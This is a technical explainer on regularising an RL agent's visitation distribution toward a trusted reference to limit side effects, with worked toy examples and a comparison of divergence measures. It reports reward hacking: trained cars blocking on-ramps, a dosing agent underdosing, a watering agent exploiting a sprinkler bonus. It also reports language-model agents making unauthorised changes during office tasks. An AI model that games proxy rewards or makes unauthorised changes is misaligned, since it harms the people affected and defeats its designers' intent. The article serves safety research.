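# Limiting an agent's side effects by regularising where it spends its time

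## What a visitation distribution is and how side effects show in it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that chooses actions, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number that the designer's rule assigns to each step. If the rule leaves something out, the agent loses no reward by damaging it. For example, if a delivery robot gets more reward for arriving sooner, and the quickest route runs through a flower bed, training will tend to produce a robot that drives through it. The crushed flowers are a side effect, which is a change to the environment that the task did not call for and the reward does not account for.

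Over many runs, an agent with a fixed policy spends a certain share of its time in each situation. These shares form its visitation distribution, which many papers call the occupancy measure. One way to limit side effects is to pick an existing pattern of behaviour that the designer trusts, such as that of a slower and more careful robot, and penalise the new agent during training for departing from it. This penalty is a distribution-level regulariser, a term in the training objective that depends on the agent's whole visitation distribution rather than on single actions or states.

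### The parts of a reinforcement learning problem

A robot has to cross a courtyard from one gate to another. At each time step it is in a state s, here the square it stands on. It takes an action a, here a move to a neighbouring square, and the next state is s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). Every move succeeds in this courtyard, though some would fail on ice. The robot receives a reward R(s, a), here −1 for every step until it reaches the far gate. Its policy π gives the probability π(a | s) that it takes action a in state s. One run from gate to gate is an episode.

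The robot has two routes. The direct route takes 10 steps, one of them through a flower bed, and the detour around the bed takes 14. The reward has no term for the flower bed.

The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. Researchers usually multiply the reward at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less and the sum stays finite even if the episode never ends. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over the randomness in the environment and the policy.

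### From a policy to shares of time

The visitation distribution of a policy assigns to each pair of state and action the discounted share of time that the policy spends there:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

In the formula for μ(s, a), Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) is the chance that the robot, t steps into a run, stands on square s and makes move a. The sum adds these chances over all time steps from t = 0 onwards, giving earlier visits more weight. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), and the factor 1 − γ in front cancels that, so the shares sum to 1. Suppose that after every step someone switches the robot off with probability 1 − γ. Then μ(s, a) is the probability that the robot's last act was to make move a from square s. With γ = 0.99, the average run would last 100 steps. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) call μ the policy's statistical "footprint" in *Optimal Transport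 Meets Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods that compare such distributions. Summing μ(s, a) over the actions gives μ(s), the share of time the robot spends on square s, whatever it does there.

For tasks of a fixed length H, *Mapping Navigation Instructions to Continuous Control Actions with Position-Visitation Prediction* (2018) uses an undiscounted version, which averages the probability of being in state s over the H time steps. For a single recorded run, this is the number of visits to each state divided by the length of the run. Zhu and colleagues call the result a bag of states because it records which states occurred but not their order. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, cautions that counting decisions measures time only if each decision takes equally long; otherwise the analyst has to weight each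 visit by its duration. In the courtyard every step takes the same time, so counting visits also measures time.

Not every set of shares that sums to 1 is possible. The robot cannot spend time on a square without having started there or having arrived from somewhere, and the flow constraint puts this into an equation. Write p₀(s) for the probability that a run starts in state s, and let (x, b) range over all pairs of a previous state and the action taken in it:

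μ(s) = (1 − γ) p₀(s) + γ Σ μ(x, b) P(s | x, b)

The left side is the time spent in s. The right side adds the share that begins there to the discounted share that flows in from elsewhere. In the courtyard, a square that the robot enters only from the flower bed has γ times the bed's share. The constraint therefore prevents a designer from setting the bed's share to zero while leaving the rest of the direct route unchanged. The squares beyond the bed would lose their inflow, and the robot would have to reach the gate by the detour, which takes four more steps.

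The flow constraint also makes the visitation distribution a complete description of the agent's behaviour in the states it visits. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, recover the policy by dividing μ(s, a) by μ(s), which gives the probability of action a in state s. In states the agent never visits, μ(s) is zero, so the division is undefined and any action probabilities are consistent with the distribution. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the same correspondence as one-to-one on the states reachable from the start. Choosing a policy is therefore equivalent to choosing a distribution that satisfies the flow constraint. These distributions form a polytope, a many-sided solid with flat faces, and any mixture of two of them also satisfies the constraint.

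### Return as an average over the distribution

In these variables the usual objective becomes very simple. The expected discounted return is a sum over time of γᵗ times the expected reward at step t, and that expected reward is itself a sum over all pairs of Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) times R(s, a). Swapping the order of the two sums collects, for each pair, exactly the quantity in the definition of μ:

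expected return = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ μ(s, a) R(s, a)

Return is therefore the average reward under the visitation distribution, multiplied by a constant. Some papers define return so that this constant cancels, including *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), whose training method is one of the main examples of a distribution-level regulariser. In an undiscounted episode, the constant is the episode's length, so it can't be ignored when lengths differ. The courtyard robot, for example, averages −1 per step on either route, and the returns differ only because the routes take different numbers of steps.

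The formula is linear in μ. If the designer adds a reward of −c for every step in some region, the return falls by c times the time spent there. Every objective that assigns a fixed reward to each state and action is linear in this way. A measure of how far μ is from another distribution is generally not linear, and the two kinds of objective can lead to different behaviour.

### Side effects

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard account of the problem. In its example, a robot earns reward for moving a box across a room and has a vase of water in its path. If the reward covers only the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the others, so an agent optimising it may cause major disruption for even a tiny gain on the task. The paper also suggests that side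 effects will be bad on average, because the existing state of the environment may reflect human preferences and a disruption moves the environment away from that state.

Amodei and colleagues then consider several ways to penalise "change to the environment" in general. The crudest penalises the distance between the present state and the initial one, which would make the agent resist every change, including those caused by nature or other people. A better candidate compares the future state, or the distribution over future states, with what would have followed if the agent had been passive, for instance by standing still. This excludes changes that would have happened anyway. But passivity is hard to define, because stopping can itself do harm, as when a robot carrying a heavy box suddenly goes limp. So they suggest replacing the passive policy with one known to be safe but suboptimal, and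 improving from there.

Distribution-level regularisers take up this last suggestion, but they pool visits over the whole run instead of comparing outcomes at one moment. Other researchers started from the same suggestion and developed penalties on what an agent makes unreachable or unachievable. A warning from 2016 that the result may depend heavily on how the designer represents the state applies to both approaches. For example, a spinning fan can be represented as a constant environment or as one that never stops changing.

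Laidlaw and colleagues give an example of damage that is clearly visible in the visitation distribution. They trained self-driving cars, mixed in with simulated human drivers, to maximise average traffic speed. Average speed was a proxy reward, the one the agent trains on. The true reward, which captures what the designer wants, was the negative of everyone's total commuting time. The trained cars learned to block the highway on-ramps, so highway traffic ran freely and average speed rose while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. By the true reward, the outcome was about 25 times as bad as under a policy modelled on ordinary human driving. Human drivers hardly ever stop for good on an on-ramp, so comparing the two visitation distributions would show the trained policy spending a lot of time in states that the human-like policy almost never visits.

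Side effects are also common in language-model agents that use software tools. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, connect this setting to the older reinforcement learning work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 language models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and recorded every change the user had not authorised, such as adding a comment to an internal ticket while replying to a customer. These changes occurred in 15.2% of all runs and 12.8% of successful ones. Much of this came from deliberately ambiguous requests, where the safe behaviour was to ask first; on unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. The benchmark counts unauthorised changes but does not measure how harmful they were. Still, it shows a difference between DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 that a task success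 score would miss, since they completed 87.6% and 88.1% of tasks but had unauthorised change rates of 23.9% and 7.5%.

### The courtyard in numbers

In the courtyard, the visitation distribution gives the fraction of steps that the robot starts on each square. In *Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Distance Regularisation, with Applications to Multipolicy Learning*, Abdullah, Pacchiano and Draief (2018) calculated the same distribution for an agent on a 7-by-10 grid of hills.

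| | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 10 | 14 |
| Return (undiscounted) | −10 | −14 |
| Share of time on each square of the route | 10% | about 7.1% |
| Share of time in the flower bed | 10% | 0% |

An agent without a regulariser compares returns of −10 and −14 and takes the direct route. Its visitation distribution includes the 10% of its time spent in the flower bed, but the return gives each step there the same −1 as a step on paving, so being in the bed doesn't affect the choice. The robot would trample the flowers even if the detour took 11 steps and the direct route saved only one step.

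The bed's share also depends on how the distribution is defined. In the discounted version, researchers usually let the robot rest at the far gate forever with a reward of zero, so that every run is infinitely long. With γ = 0.99, and the bed as the sixth square on the direct route, the bed's share is 0.01 × 0.99⁵, or just under 1%. About 90% of the distribution is now at the gate. The robot behaves exactly as before and does the same damage to the flowers, but the number that a regulariser would act on is ten times smaller. It therefore helps to check which convention a paper uses before borrowing its settings.

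### Return minus a charge for divergence

The general objective is

maximise: expected return − λ × D(μ, μ_ref)

μ_ref is the distribution the designer wants the agent to stay close to. It may come from a reference policy, which is a trusted policy whose visits the designer can record, or it may be a target distribution that the designer writes down or learns directly. D measures the difference between the two distributions, using for example the KL divergence, the chi-squared divergence or the Wasserstein distance. It is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. The regularisation weight λ sets how much return the agent will give up to reduce the difference by one unit. In an early version by Abdullah and colleagues, the sign of the weight determines whether the method draws the agent towards a fixed distribution or pushes it away, so the distribution can represent either good or bad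 behaviour. Their grid experiment used attraction to a known good route to speed up learning and did not involve damage.

Suppose the reference is a robot that always takes the detour. The new robot scores −14 if it copies the reference exactly, since the difference is then zero, and −10 − λD if it goes straight across. It takes the detour once λD exceeds 4, the value of the steps saved by going straight.

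Unlike an ordinary penalty for entering the bed, the regulariser can make mixing routes better than always taking either one. Let p be the fraction of runs in which the robot goes straight across. Its expected return is −14 + 4p, and it spends 0.1p of an average run in the bed. The reference never enters the bed, so a toy measure of the difference is the square of that share. With λ = 400, the objective becomes −14 + 4p − 4p². The robot scores −14 if it always takes the detour or always goes straight across, and its best score, −13, comes from taking each route half the time.

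No fixed penalty has this effect. If the penalty for entering the bed is less than 4, the robot always enters it, and if it is more than 4, the robot never does. At exactly 4, every value of p scores −14, so the coin flip is no better than any other choice. Zahavy and colleagues prove more generally that for any fixed reward some policy without randomness is optimal, while certain convex objectives, a class that includes KL divergence from an expert's visitation distribution, have optima that only a randomising policy can reach. The regulariser acts more like a penalty that depends on how often the robot crosses the bed. Under the toy measure, the penalty for an additional crossing is 8p, which is 0 for a robot that never crosses and 4 for one that crosses half the time. Training therefore has to keep updating the penalty as the policy changes, and Zahavy and colleagues show that a standard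 reinforcement learning algorithm can still be used if a second procedure supplies the changing reward.

The toy regulariser halves the trampling of the flowers at a weight where a designer might have hoped to end it. Other measures penalise a first visit to forbidden ground far more heavily.

### Why not simply fine the robot?

With one known flower bed, a penalty is the better tool. Adding a penalty of 5 to the usual −1 for the step through the bed lowers the direct route's return to −15, so the agent prefers the detour, which returns −14. This requires no reference policy, and the penalty's effect is easy to see. Amodei and colleagues make a similar point about a vase, noting that a designer who is worried about it in advance can always add a negative reward for breaking it. They add that the agent could disrupt many other things, including electrical sockets and the walls of the room,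 and that identifying and penalising every possible disruption may not be feasible.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, show how a competent designer can make this omission. Alice builds a robot to reach a target and expects it to meet only grass and dirt paths. She writes a reward that favours dirt over grass, and it works when she tests it on that terrain. Then the robot meets lava, for which the reward has no penalty, and drives straight through. Choosing the weights for grass and dirt more carefully would not have helped, because she had left out lava. (Their remedy, unlike the one discussed here, is for the robot to treat the written reward as evidence about what Alice wanted and to plan cautiously where that evidence is lacking.) Replacing penalties with hard constraints does not avoid the problem because, as Laidlaw and colleagues remark, it shifts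 the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the constraints. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, note that designers often base their proxy rewards on rules of thumb or on noisy and limited data, so gaps are to be expected.

Acceptable behaviour is often much easier to demonstrate than to specify. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving as an example. A good driver balances following distance, speed, choice of lane, distance from pedestrians and more. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could write down how much weight each factor should get. People teach driving by demonstrating it rather than by stating a reward function. In a recording of careful driving, the states that careful drivers avoid are missing or rare, including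 many that nobody would have thought to list as forbidden.

However, a regulariser that compares distributions has no information about which differences do harm. If the courtyard had a third route, 11 steps long over bare paving, and the reference robot never used it, the regulariser would penalise it too. A large enough λ would then rule out this harmless shortcut along with the harmful one. If the reference robot clips the edge of the flower bed on its way round, the reference distribution includes those visits, and the new robot can do the same without penalty.

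## Choosing the reference distribution and what to compare

A distribution-level regulariser protects against side effects only as well as its reference distribution allows. The designer can use a trusted policy's visits or a hand-written target as the reference, or use the visits of a policy known to behave badly and push the agent away from them. The designer also has to decide whether to compare the actions chosen in each state, the states visited, state-action pairs, or summaries of whole runs.

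### A trusted policy

*Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), the first version of *Correlated Proxies*, counts a policy as safe if it performs reasonably well without reward hacking, which means scoring well on the proxy reward but badly on the true one. A safe policy can still be far from optimal.

They built the reference policy for traffic by training a network to imitate the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard approximation of human driving. For a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, they imitated an insulin controller that the simulator's designers had tuned. For a simulated pandemic, they imitated a mixture of hand-written lockdown rules and strategies that governments had used. In a small grid game about watering tomatoes, they trained a policy on the true reward and then made it act at random 10% of the time, to leave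 room for improvement. This last method only works in a test, because a designer who could write down the true reward would not need a regulariser.

Unlike a fixed recording, a policy can be run again. If a gardener moves the flower bed, a robot that steers around flowers will produce a new distribution for the changed courtyard, while last year's recording may lead through the new bed. Laidlaw and colleagues collect new runs from the reference policy in every round of training, which is easy in a simulator but difficult on a real road. A policy that imitates demonstrators may behave oddly in states they rarely or never reached, and it stops being a useful guide there.

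Staying near a good reference restricts the agent everywhere at once. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that return means the average reward under the visitation distribution. Then, for any reward function,

|return of reference − return of agent| ≤ Σ |μ_ref(s, a) − μ(s, a)|

The visitation shares are the weights in that average, so shifting them by a total of 0.1 cannot change it by more than 0.1. This holds even if the designer does not know the true reward. The same arithmetic limits the agent's time in any region, such as the flower bed, the pond or the vegetable patch. If the absolute differences add up to 0.1, the agent's share in any one region is at most 0.05 above the reference's, because every excess in one place needs an equal shortfall elsewhere.

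### A target written by experts

When there is no policy to record, the designer can write down a reference distribution instead. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning through Optimal Transport Theory* (Baheri, 2023) proposes specifying a "risk distribution" over states and subtracting from the return λ times the cost of transporting the agent's state distribution onto it. Despite its name, the risk distribution gives safer states more probability. The paper's first theorem is that the policy with the lowest transport cost is "safer", in the sense that its state distribution is closer to the target. This is true by definition, so the theorem gives no reason to think that a policy close to the target does less harm, which depends on how good the target is.

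*Optimal Transport-Assisted Risk-Sensitive Q-Learning* (Shahrooei and Baheri, 2024) defines a target distribution for a 15-by-15 grid with obstacles. Each square starts with a score of 1 and loses 0.3 for every border or obstacle next to it, except the goal, which keeps a score of 1. Dividing the scores by their total turns them into a distribution. Under this target, a square beside one obstacle should get 70% as much of the agent's time as an open square, and a square with obstacles on two sides should get 40%, so these squares are discouraged but not forbidden. Shahrooei and Baheri say a primary concern is that the target needs to be accurate, which can be hard to achieve in a complex environment.

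A safety score also doesn't measure how much time a robot should spend in each place. Paving in a far corner of the courtyard is as safe as paving on the detour, so a target based on safety scores gives both the same mass. But a robot crossing from gate to gate has no reason to visit the corner, and the flow constraint prevents it from crossing quickly while spreading its time evenly over the courtyard. Even a perfect robot would therefore be some distance from the target, and the regulariser would reward it for wandering. A better target would put mass only where a competent robot goes, but specifying that target is close to designing the reference policy by hand.

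A target can also be too narrow. *f-Policy Gradients* (Agarwal, Stone and colleagues, 2023) places all the mass on the goal state, which helps an agent find goals that it has rarely or never reached. This target was not meant to prevent damage, and it would not do so in the courtyard. In the discounted version, the direct route through the flowers puts about 90% of the distribution at the far gate and the detour puts about 87% there, so the direct route matches the target better.

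### Pushing away from bad behaviour

If the designer has only a bad example, the regulariser can reward distance from it instead of penalising distance. Abdullah and colleagues intended this for finding backup policies rather than for avoiding harm. For example, the operator of a telecommunications network may want a backup policy that relies on different links from the main one, in case some links fail. In their test, two agents on a plane with two goals learned to repel each other and settled on different policies, neither of which was harmful.

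Laidlaw and colleagues apply repulsion to safety in two stages. They first train a policy on the proxy reward alone and let it hack. Then they train a second policy on the same proxy reward plus λ times the KL divergence of its visitation distribution from the first policy's. In the traffic environment, the second policy gets a bonus for spending time in states where no car is parked on the on-ramp. The method requires someone to notice that the first policy is hacking.

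Repulsion gives a much weaker assurance than attraction. A robot that keeps far from the flower-bed route could be on the detour or in the vegetable patch. Neither shares any squares with the bad route, so both are as far from it as possible when measured by the share of time spent in each square, and a robot following the proxy reward will take whichever is quicker. Repulsion failed in this way in the traffic results at some of the strongest weights, where the typical repelled policy did more than three times as badly by the true reward as the original hack, although at several weights it did better than the human-like reference.

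Another problem is that a repulsion bonus keeps growing with distance from the bad policy, whereas an attraction penalty falls to zero when the agent matches the reference. Under the KL divergence, the bonus has no upper limit, because spending any time in a state that the bad policy never enters makes the divergence infinite. In principle, a robot on its way to the flower bed could collect the bonus by stepping briefly onto a square that the bad policy never enters.

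Attraction and repulsion can also work together. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, sort recorded episodes into successes and failures and add this bonus to the reward for completing the task:

λ × log( share of (s, a) among successes / share of (s, a) among failures )

Both shares refer to the same time step of an episode. The bonus is positive where successful episodes went more often and negative where failed ones did. It combines the two kinds of regulariser. It equals the logarithm of the agent's own share divided by the failures' share, minus the logarithm of the agent's share divided by the successes' share, because the agent's share cancels. Averaged over the agent's visits, these two terms are its KL divergence from the failures minus its KL divergence from the successes. Because of the cancellation,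 the bonus for each state and action is fixed as long as the recorded episodes stay the same, so ordinary reinforcement learning can maximise it.

The published method also caps the bonus and, in its theoretical version, gives the largest possible penalty to any pair that appears in neither set of episodes. Because the vegetable patch is unknown territory, this version would penalise it, whereas pure repulsion would not. In practice, a trained network estimates the ratio, and its estimates for unfamiliar states depend on how it generalises.

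Tsao and colleagues wanted robots to learn manipulation tasks faster, and their labels record only whether the robot finished the task. A delivery across the flower bed would therefore count as a success, and later robots would be drawn to the squares it crossed. To use the method against side effects, someone would have to label episodes by the damage done. This may still be easier than writing a penalty, because a gardener can look at the courtyard after a run and see whether anything is crushed.

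### Comparing actions or comparing where they lead

An action-level regulariser looks at each state the agent visits and compares the probabilities that the two policies give to each action there. With the KL divergence, the penalty is λ times

(1 − γ) × expected value of Σₜ γᵗ KL( π(· | sₜ) ‖ π_ref(· | sₜ) )

The difference between the two policies' action probabilities is simple to compute, since both policies can output these probabilities. However, a small change in action probabilities can have large consequences.

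Suppose a human-like driver on an on-ramp merges with a 5% chance at each time step, and a trained car never merges. Their action probabilities differ by only five percentage points, and the KL divergence is about 0.05. But after 100 steps, the human-like driver has less than a 1% chance of still being on the ramp, while the trained car is still there. With a discount factor of 0.99, the human-like driver spends about 83% of its time on the highway and the trained car spends none. Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar two-state environment to prove that a policy can be arbitrarily close to the reference in its actions and still lose almost all of the true reward.

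Insulin dosing has the same structure. In the diabetes simulator, the proxy reward prioritises the cost of treatment and the true reward measures the risk to the patient's health, so the agent has an incentive to underdose. To simplify, suppose that each dose is slightly smaller than the reference's and leaves blood glucose 1 mg/dL higher than it would have been. No single dose looks unusual, but if the increases accumulate, after 100 doses a patient who would have been at 120 mg/dL is at 220, well outside the healthy range. By then the reference's doses could be wrong too, because the imitated controller has treated few patients at that level. Comparing states detects the high glucose directly.

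The opposite error also occurs, where a large change in actions does no harm. In the tomato game, the proxy reward includes a large bonus for reaching a sprinkler, where every tomato appears to be watered. Laidlaw and colleagues compared a cautious reference policy with a better watering policy and with one that hacks the reward by going to the sprinkler. The hacking policy was closer to the reference than the better policy in action probabilities, but farther in visitation distributions, because the reference and the better policy both spent most of their time watering tomatoes.

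The designer can compare states alone or states together with actions. If the true reward depends only on the state, comparing states is enough, and it leaves the agent free to change its actions in harmless ways. For example, a reference robot might pause before every move on the detour. In an undiscounted episode, it spends the same share of its steps on each square as a robot that never pauses, so comparing states lets the new robot drop the pauses without penalty. Comparing state-action pairs would penalise this change, because half of the reference's steps are pauses. But if the robot could do harm by sounding a loud horn, and the state recorded only its position, comparing states would not detect the noise. Laidlaw and colleagues got similar results from the two methods and recommend trying both.

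Abdullah and colleagues turn each whole run into a set of features and compare the distributions of those features. In the hill grid, the features were the shares of the run spent on each cell, and in the test with two goals, the only feature was the agent's horizontal position. Unlike a single visitation distribution, this keeps runs separate. For example, a robot that spends 10% of every run in the flower bed has the same pooled distribution as one that spends 20% of half its runs there and stays out in the other half, if all else is equal. Comparing runs would distinguish the two robots, which matters if a long visit does far more damage than two short ones. But the features have to capture the damage, and horizontal position alone would not distinguish a flower bed from the paving directly north of it.

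### Why almost no action-level regulariser can bound the loss

In the later version of their paper, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a better measure of the difference between actions will not, in general, solve the problem shown by the on-ramp example. Their theorem covers the f-divergences, a family of measures built from ratios of probabilities that includes the KL and chi-squared divergences, and it allows the designer to rescale or transform the result in many ways. For any such action-level regulariser, there is an environment in which some policy beats the reference on the regularised proxy objective but does worse than the reference on the true reward. This holds however strongly the proxy and true rewards correlate under the reference, as long as the correlation is not perfect.

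The proof uses four states. Here they are with a correlation of 0.4 and a discount factor close to 1:

| State | True reward | Proxy reward | Reference's share of time | New policy's share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | 35% | 35% |
| B | −1 | −1 | 35% | 35% |
| C | +1 | −1 | 15% | 10% |
| D | −1 | +1 | 15% | 20% |

An agent that starts in A, B or D stays there. An agent in C can either stay or move to D for good. At each step in C, the reference policy moves to D with probability 1 − γ and the new policy with probability 2(1 − γ), or 1% and 2% when γ = 0.99. Compared with the reference policy, the new policy gets 0.1 more average proxy reward and 0.1 less average true reward.

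The action-level penalty for this change is tiny, so with the KL divergence, λ must be about 250 to cancel the gain in proxy reward. At γ = 0.999, the chances of moving are 0.1% and 0.2%, the shares in the table are almost the same, and λ must be about 2,600. As γ approaches 1, the required weight grows without limit, so any weight fixed in advance will be too small for some environment. A KL penalty on the visitation distribution needs a weight of only about 6 in both cases, because it responds to the shift from C to D.

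To prove the theorem, Laidlaw and colleagues fix the regulariser and then construct a bad environment for it. A designer who already knows the environment can still raise the regulariser's weight. The earlier bound on lost return even has an action-level counterpart, but it contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ), so at γ = 0.99 the designer has to keep the actions 100 times closer to the reference to get the same guarantee. Such a tight limit also blocks harmless improvements. In the on-ramp environment, Laidlaw and colleagues set the reward so that the best policy also requires the agent to act very differently after merging, and a limit strict enough to keep cars from stopping on the ramp would rule that out.

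### Chatbots and language-model agents

Developers who train language models on human feedback usually add an action-level KL penalty, which keeps the new model's outputs close to the original model's. This has worked well in practice. For single replies, a simple explanation is that the action-level and distribution-level penalties are equal, for the KL divergence and every other f-divergence. Here the prompt is the state and the whole reply is the action. Training does not change which prompts arrive, so each prompt-reply pair's share of the distribution is the probability of the prompt times the model's probability of giving that reply. Dividing one model's share by the other's cancels the probability of the prompt and leaves only the ratio of reply probabilities.

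The result also holds for the KL divergence if each token, a word or piece of a word, counts as a separate action. The state is then all the text so far, and only one sequence of tokens leads to it. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the KL divergence between the visitation distributions equals the discounted sum of the KL divergences at each token. (It is a sum over steps and not an average, so it doesn't shrink in long episodes as the penalty in the four-state example does.)

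Laidlaw and colleagues predict that the two kinds of regulariser will differ when language models act over many turns. Whether they do depends on how the designer defines a state. Their proof that the two KL penalties are equal assumes a deterministic environment, which an agent that calls web services does not have. But the penalties are still equal if the state is the full transcript, including every reply from a tool, because the probabilities of those replies are the same for both models and cancel in the ratio, just as the prompt's probability did. The penalties differ when the state describes the outside world, such as which files exist and which emails the agent has sent, because many transcripts can lead to the same state.

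This difference matters because side effects happen in the outside world. Suppose an office agent has to close a customer's account. The original model deletes the customer's record in 1% of runs and archives it in the rest, while the trained agent deletes it in 30%. This adds about 0.78 to the KL divergence. The trained agent also writes its 200-token message to the customer in a slightly different style, which adds 0.01 per token, or 2 in total. The harmless change in style therefore adds more than twice as much as the thirtyfold rise in deletions. Comparing only the customer records would keep the 0.78 and leave out the 2.

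A tight limit on the divergence between transcripts also limits the divergence between the outcomes they lead to, because the divergence between outcomes is never larger. But differences in wording may use up most of the permitted divergence, and a designer who tightens the limit to prevent deletions will also stop the agent from changing how it writes. Comparing outcomes requires a record of the outside world that can be kept for both models' runs. The log of unauthorised changes in *Task Success Is Not Enough* is a partial example, but a regulariser would also need the authorised changes, since it compares everything the two models do.

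### What a poor reference costs

A reference that does damage makes the same damage cheaper for the new agent. Return to the toy regulariser for the courtyard, which squares the difference between the two robots' shares of time in the flower bed. With λ = 400 and a reference that never entered the bed, the new robot's best choice was to go straight across in half of its runs. Now suppose that the reference itself goes straight across in one run out of five. If p is again the fraction of runs in which the new robot does so, its objective becomes

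−14 + 4p − 4(p − 0.2)²

This is highest at p = 0.7. The reference's rate of trampling has been added to the new robot's. A larger λ would bring the rate down towards 20% but never below it. Under this measure the regulariser even discourages better behaviour, because a robot that always avoids the bed receives a penalty of 0.16 for differing from the reference.

Recordings of human behaviour can have this problem too. If couriers regularly cut across the corner of a lawn, a reference made from their routes will include the lawn. The designer can remove the runs that do this before training, if someone can recognise them, or add an explicit penalty for crossing the lawn in addition to the regulariser.

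A reference that visits too few states has the opposite problem. Under the KL and chi-squared divergences, the penalty is infinite if the agent spends any time in states the reference never visits, so the agent cannot make an improvement that depends on reaching new states, however valuable. If none of the strategies behind a pandemic reference ever brought infections below a certain level, the learned policy could not do so either. The reference policy in Laidlaw and colleagues' tomato environment avoided this problem because its random actions took it to squares that a less random policy would have missed.

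Outside a simulation, where random actions are risky, a safer way to widen the reference is to pool the runs of several careful policies. Any mixture of visitation distributions satisfies the flow constraint, so some policy can match the pooled distribution exactly. In the courtyard, if even one careful robot in the pool takes the 11-step route over bare paving, those squares enter the reference and the new robot's penalty for using them is finite. The flower bed stays outside the reference as long as every robot in the pool avoids it.

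## Choosing the measure of difference

After choosing a reference distribution, the designer has to choose a measure of how far the agent's distribution is from it. The available measures differ most in how they treat places that have little or no probability under the reference, and many side effects happen there.

The agent spends a share p of its time in an undesired region B, such as the flower bed, and the reference spends a share q of its time there. In the courtyard, a robot that always goes straight across has p = 10%. A reference that goes straight across in one run out of five has q = 2%, and one that does so in one run out of a hundred has q = 0.1%.

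### Four measures that compare shares of time

In the formulas, μ is the agent's visitation distribution and μ_ref is the reference's. The sums run over all states, or over all state-action pairs if the designer compares those.

total variation = ½ Σ |μ(s) − μ_ref(s)|

Total variation is the share of its time that the agent would have to spend elsewhere to match the reference. It lies between 0 and 1.

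KL divergence = Σ μ(s) log( μ(s) / μ_ref(s) )

The KL divergence is the average of the log-ratio over the agent's own visits, with natural logarithms.

chi-squared divergence = Σ μ_ref(s) ( μ(s) / μ_ref(s) − 1 )²

The chi-squared divergence is the average squared relative difference under the reference. Expanding the square shows that it also equals the average of μ(s)/μ_ref(s) − 1 over the agent's visits, so it is easy to compare with the KL divergence. If the agent visits a state five times as often as the reference does, each visit contributes log 5, or about 1.6, to the KL average and 4 to the chi-squared average. At 100 times as often, the contributions are about 4.6 and 99. As Laidlaw and colleagues put it, the KL penalty grows linearly with the log-ratio and the chi-squared penalty grows exponentially with it.

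maximum ratio k = the largest value of μ(s) / μ_ref(s)

The maximum ratio depends only on the state where the agent most exceeds the reference.

To apply these measures to the flower bed alone, merge all the other squares into one. Merging states never increases any of the four measures, so the full divergence between the two robots is at least as large as the values here:

| | p = 10%, q = 2% | p = 10%, q = 0.1% | Increase |
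|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.08 | 0.099 | 1.2 times |
| KL divergence | 0.084 | 0.37 | 4.3 times |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.33 | 9.8 | 30 times |
| Maximum ratio | 5 | 100 | 20 times |

The robot does the same damage in both columns. Comparing the numbers within a column is little help in judging which measure is stricter, because a designer can always offset a small divergence with a large λ. The last column is more informative, since λ does not affect it. When the reference almost never enters the bed, the chi-squared penalty for entering it becomes 30 times as large, while the KL penalty becomes only about four times as large.

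### How much time each measure allows in the region

A limit on any of these measures also limits p. For total variation, this is the earlier limit based on absolute differences:

p ≤ q + total variation

For the KL divergence, Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, says that total variation is at most √(KL/2). This gives

p ≤ q + √(KL/2)

Pinsker's limit is simple but loose. In the first column of the table, where p is 10%, it only shows that p is at most 22.5%. Solving the two-state KL formula for p gives the exact limit of 10%. Once the KL divergence exceeds 2, Pinsker's limit is above 100% and no longer constrains p.

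For the chi-squared divergence, merging the states leaves two terms, (p − q)²/q for the bed and (p − q)²/(1 − q) for everything else. They add up to (p − q)²/(q(1 − q)), which cannot exceed the full divergence, so

p ≤ q + √(χ² q(1 − q))

The maximum ratio gives the simplest limit:

p ≤ kq

Suppose that a designer fixes each measure at the value that allows 10% of the agent's time in the bed when q = 2%. The exact limits for cleaner references are then:

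| | q = 2% | q = 0.1% | q = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation = 0.08 | 10% | 8.1% | 8.0% |
| KL = 0.084 | 10% | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| Chi-squared = 0.33 | 10% | 1.9% | 0.6% |
| Maximum ratio = 5 | 10% | 0.5% | 0.05% |

If the reference spends 200 times less time in the bed, the maximum ratio makes the agent's limit 200 times lower. The chi-squared limit falls roughly with the square root of the reference's time there. The KL limit falls so slowly that the agent may spend 1% of its time in the bed even if the reference spends only a millionth. Under total variation, the limit never falls below 8%.

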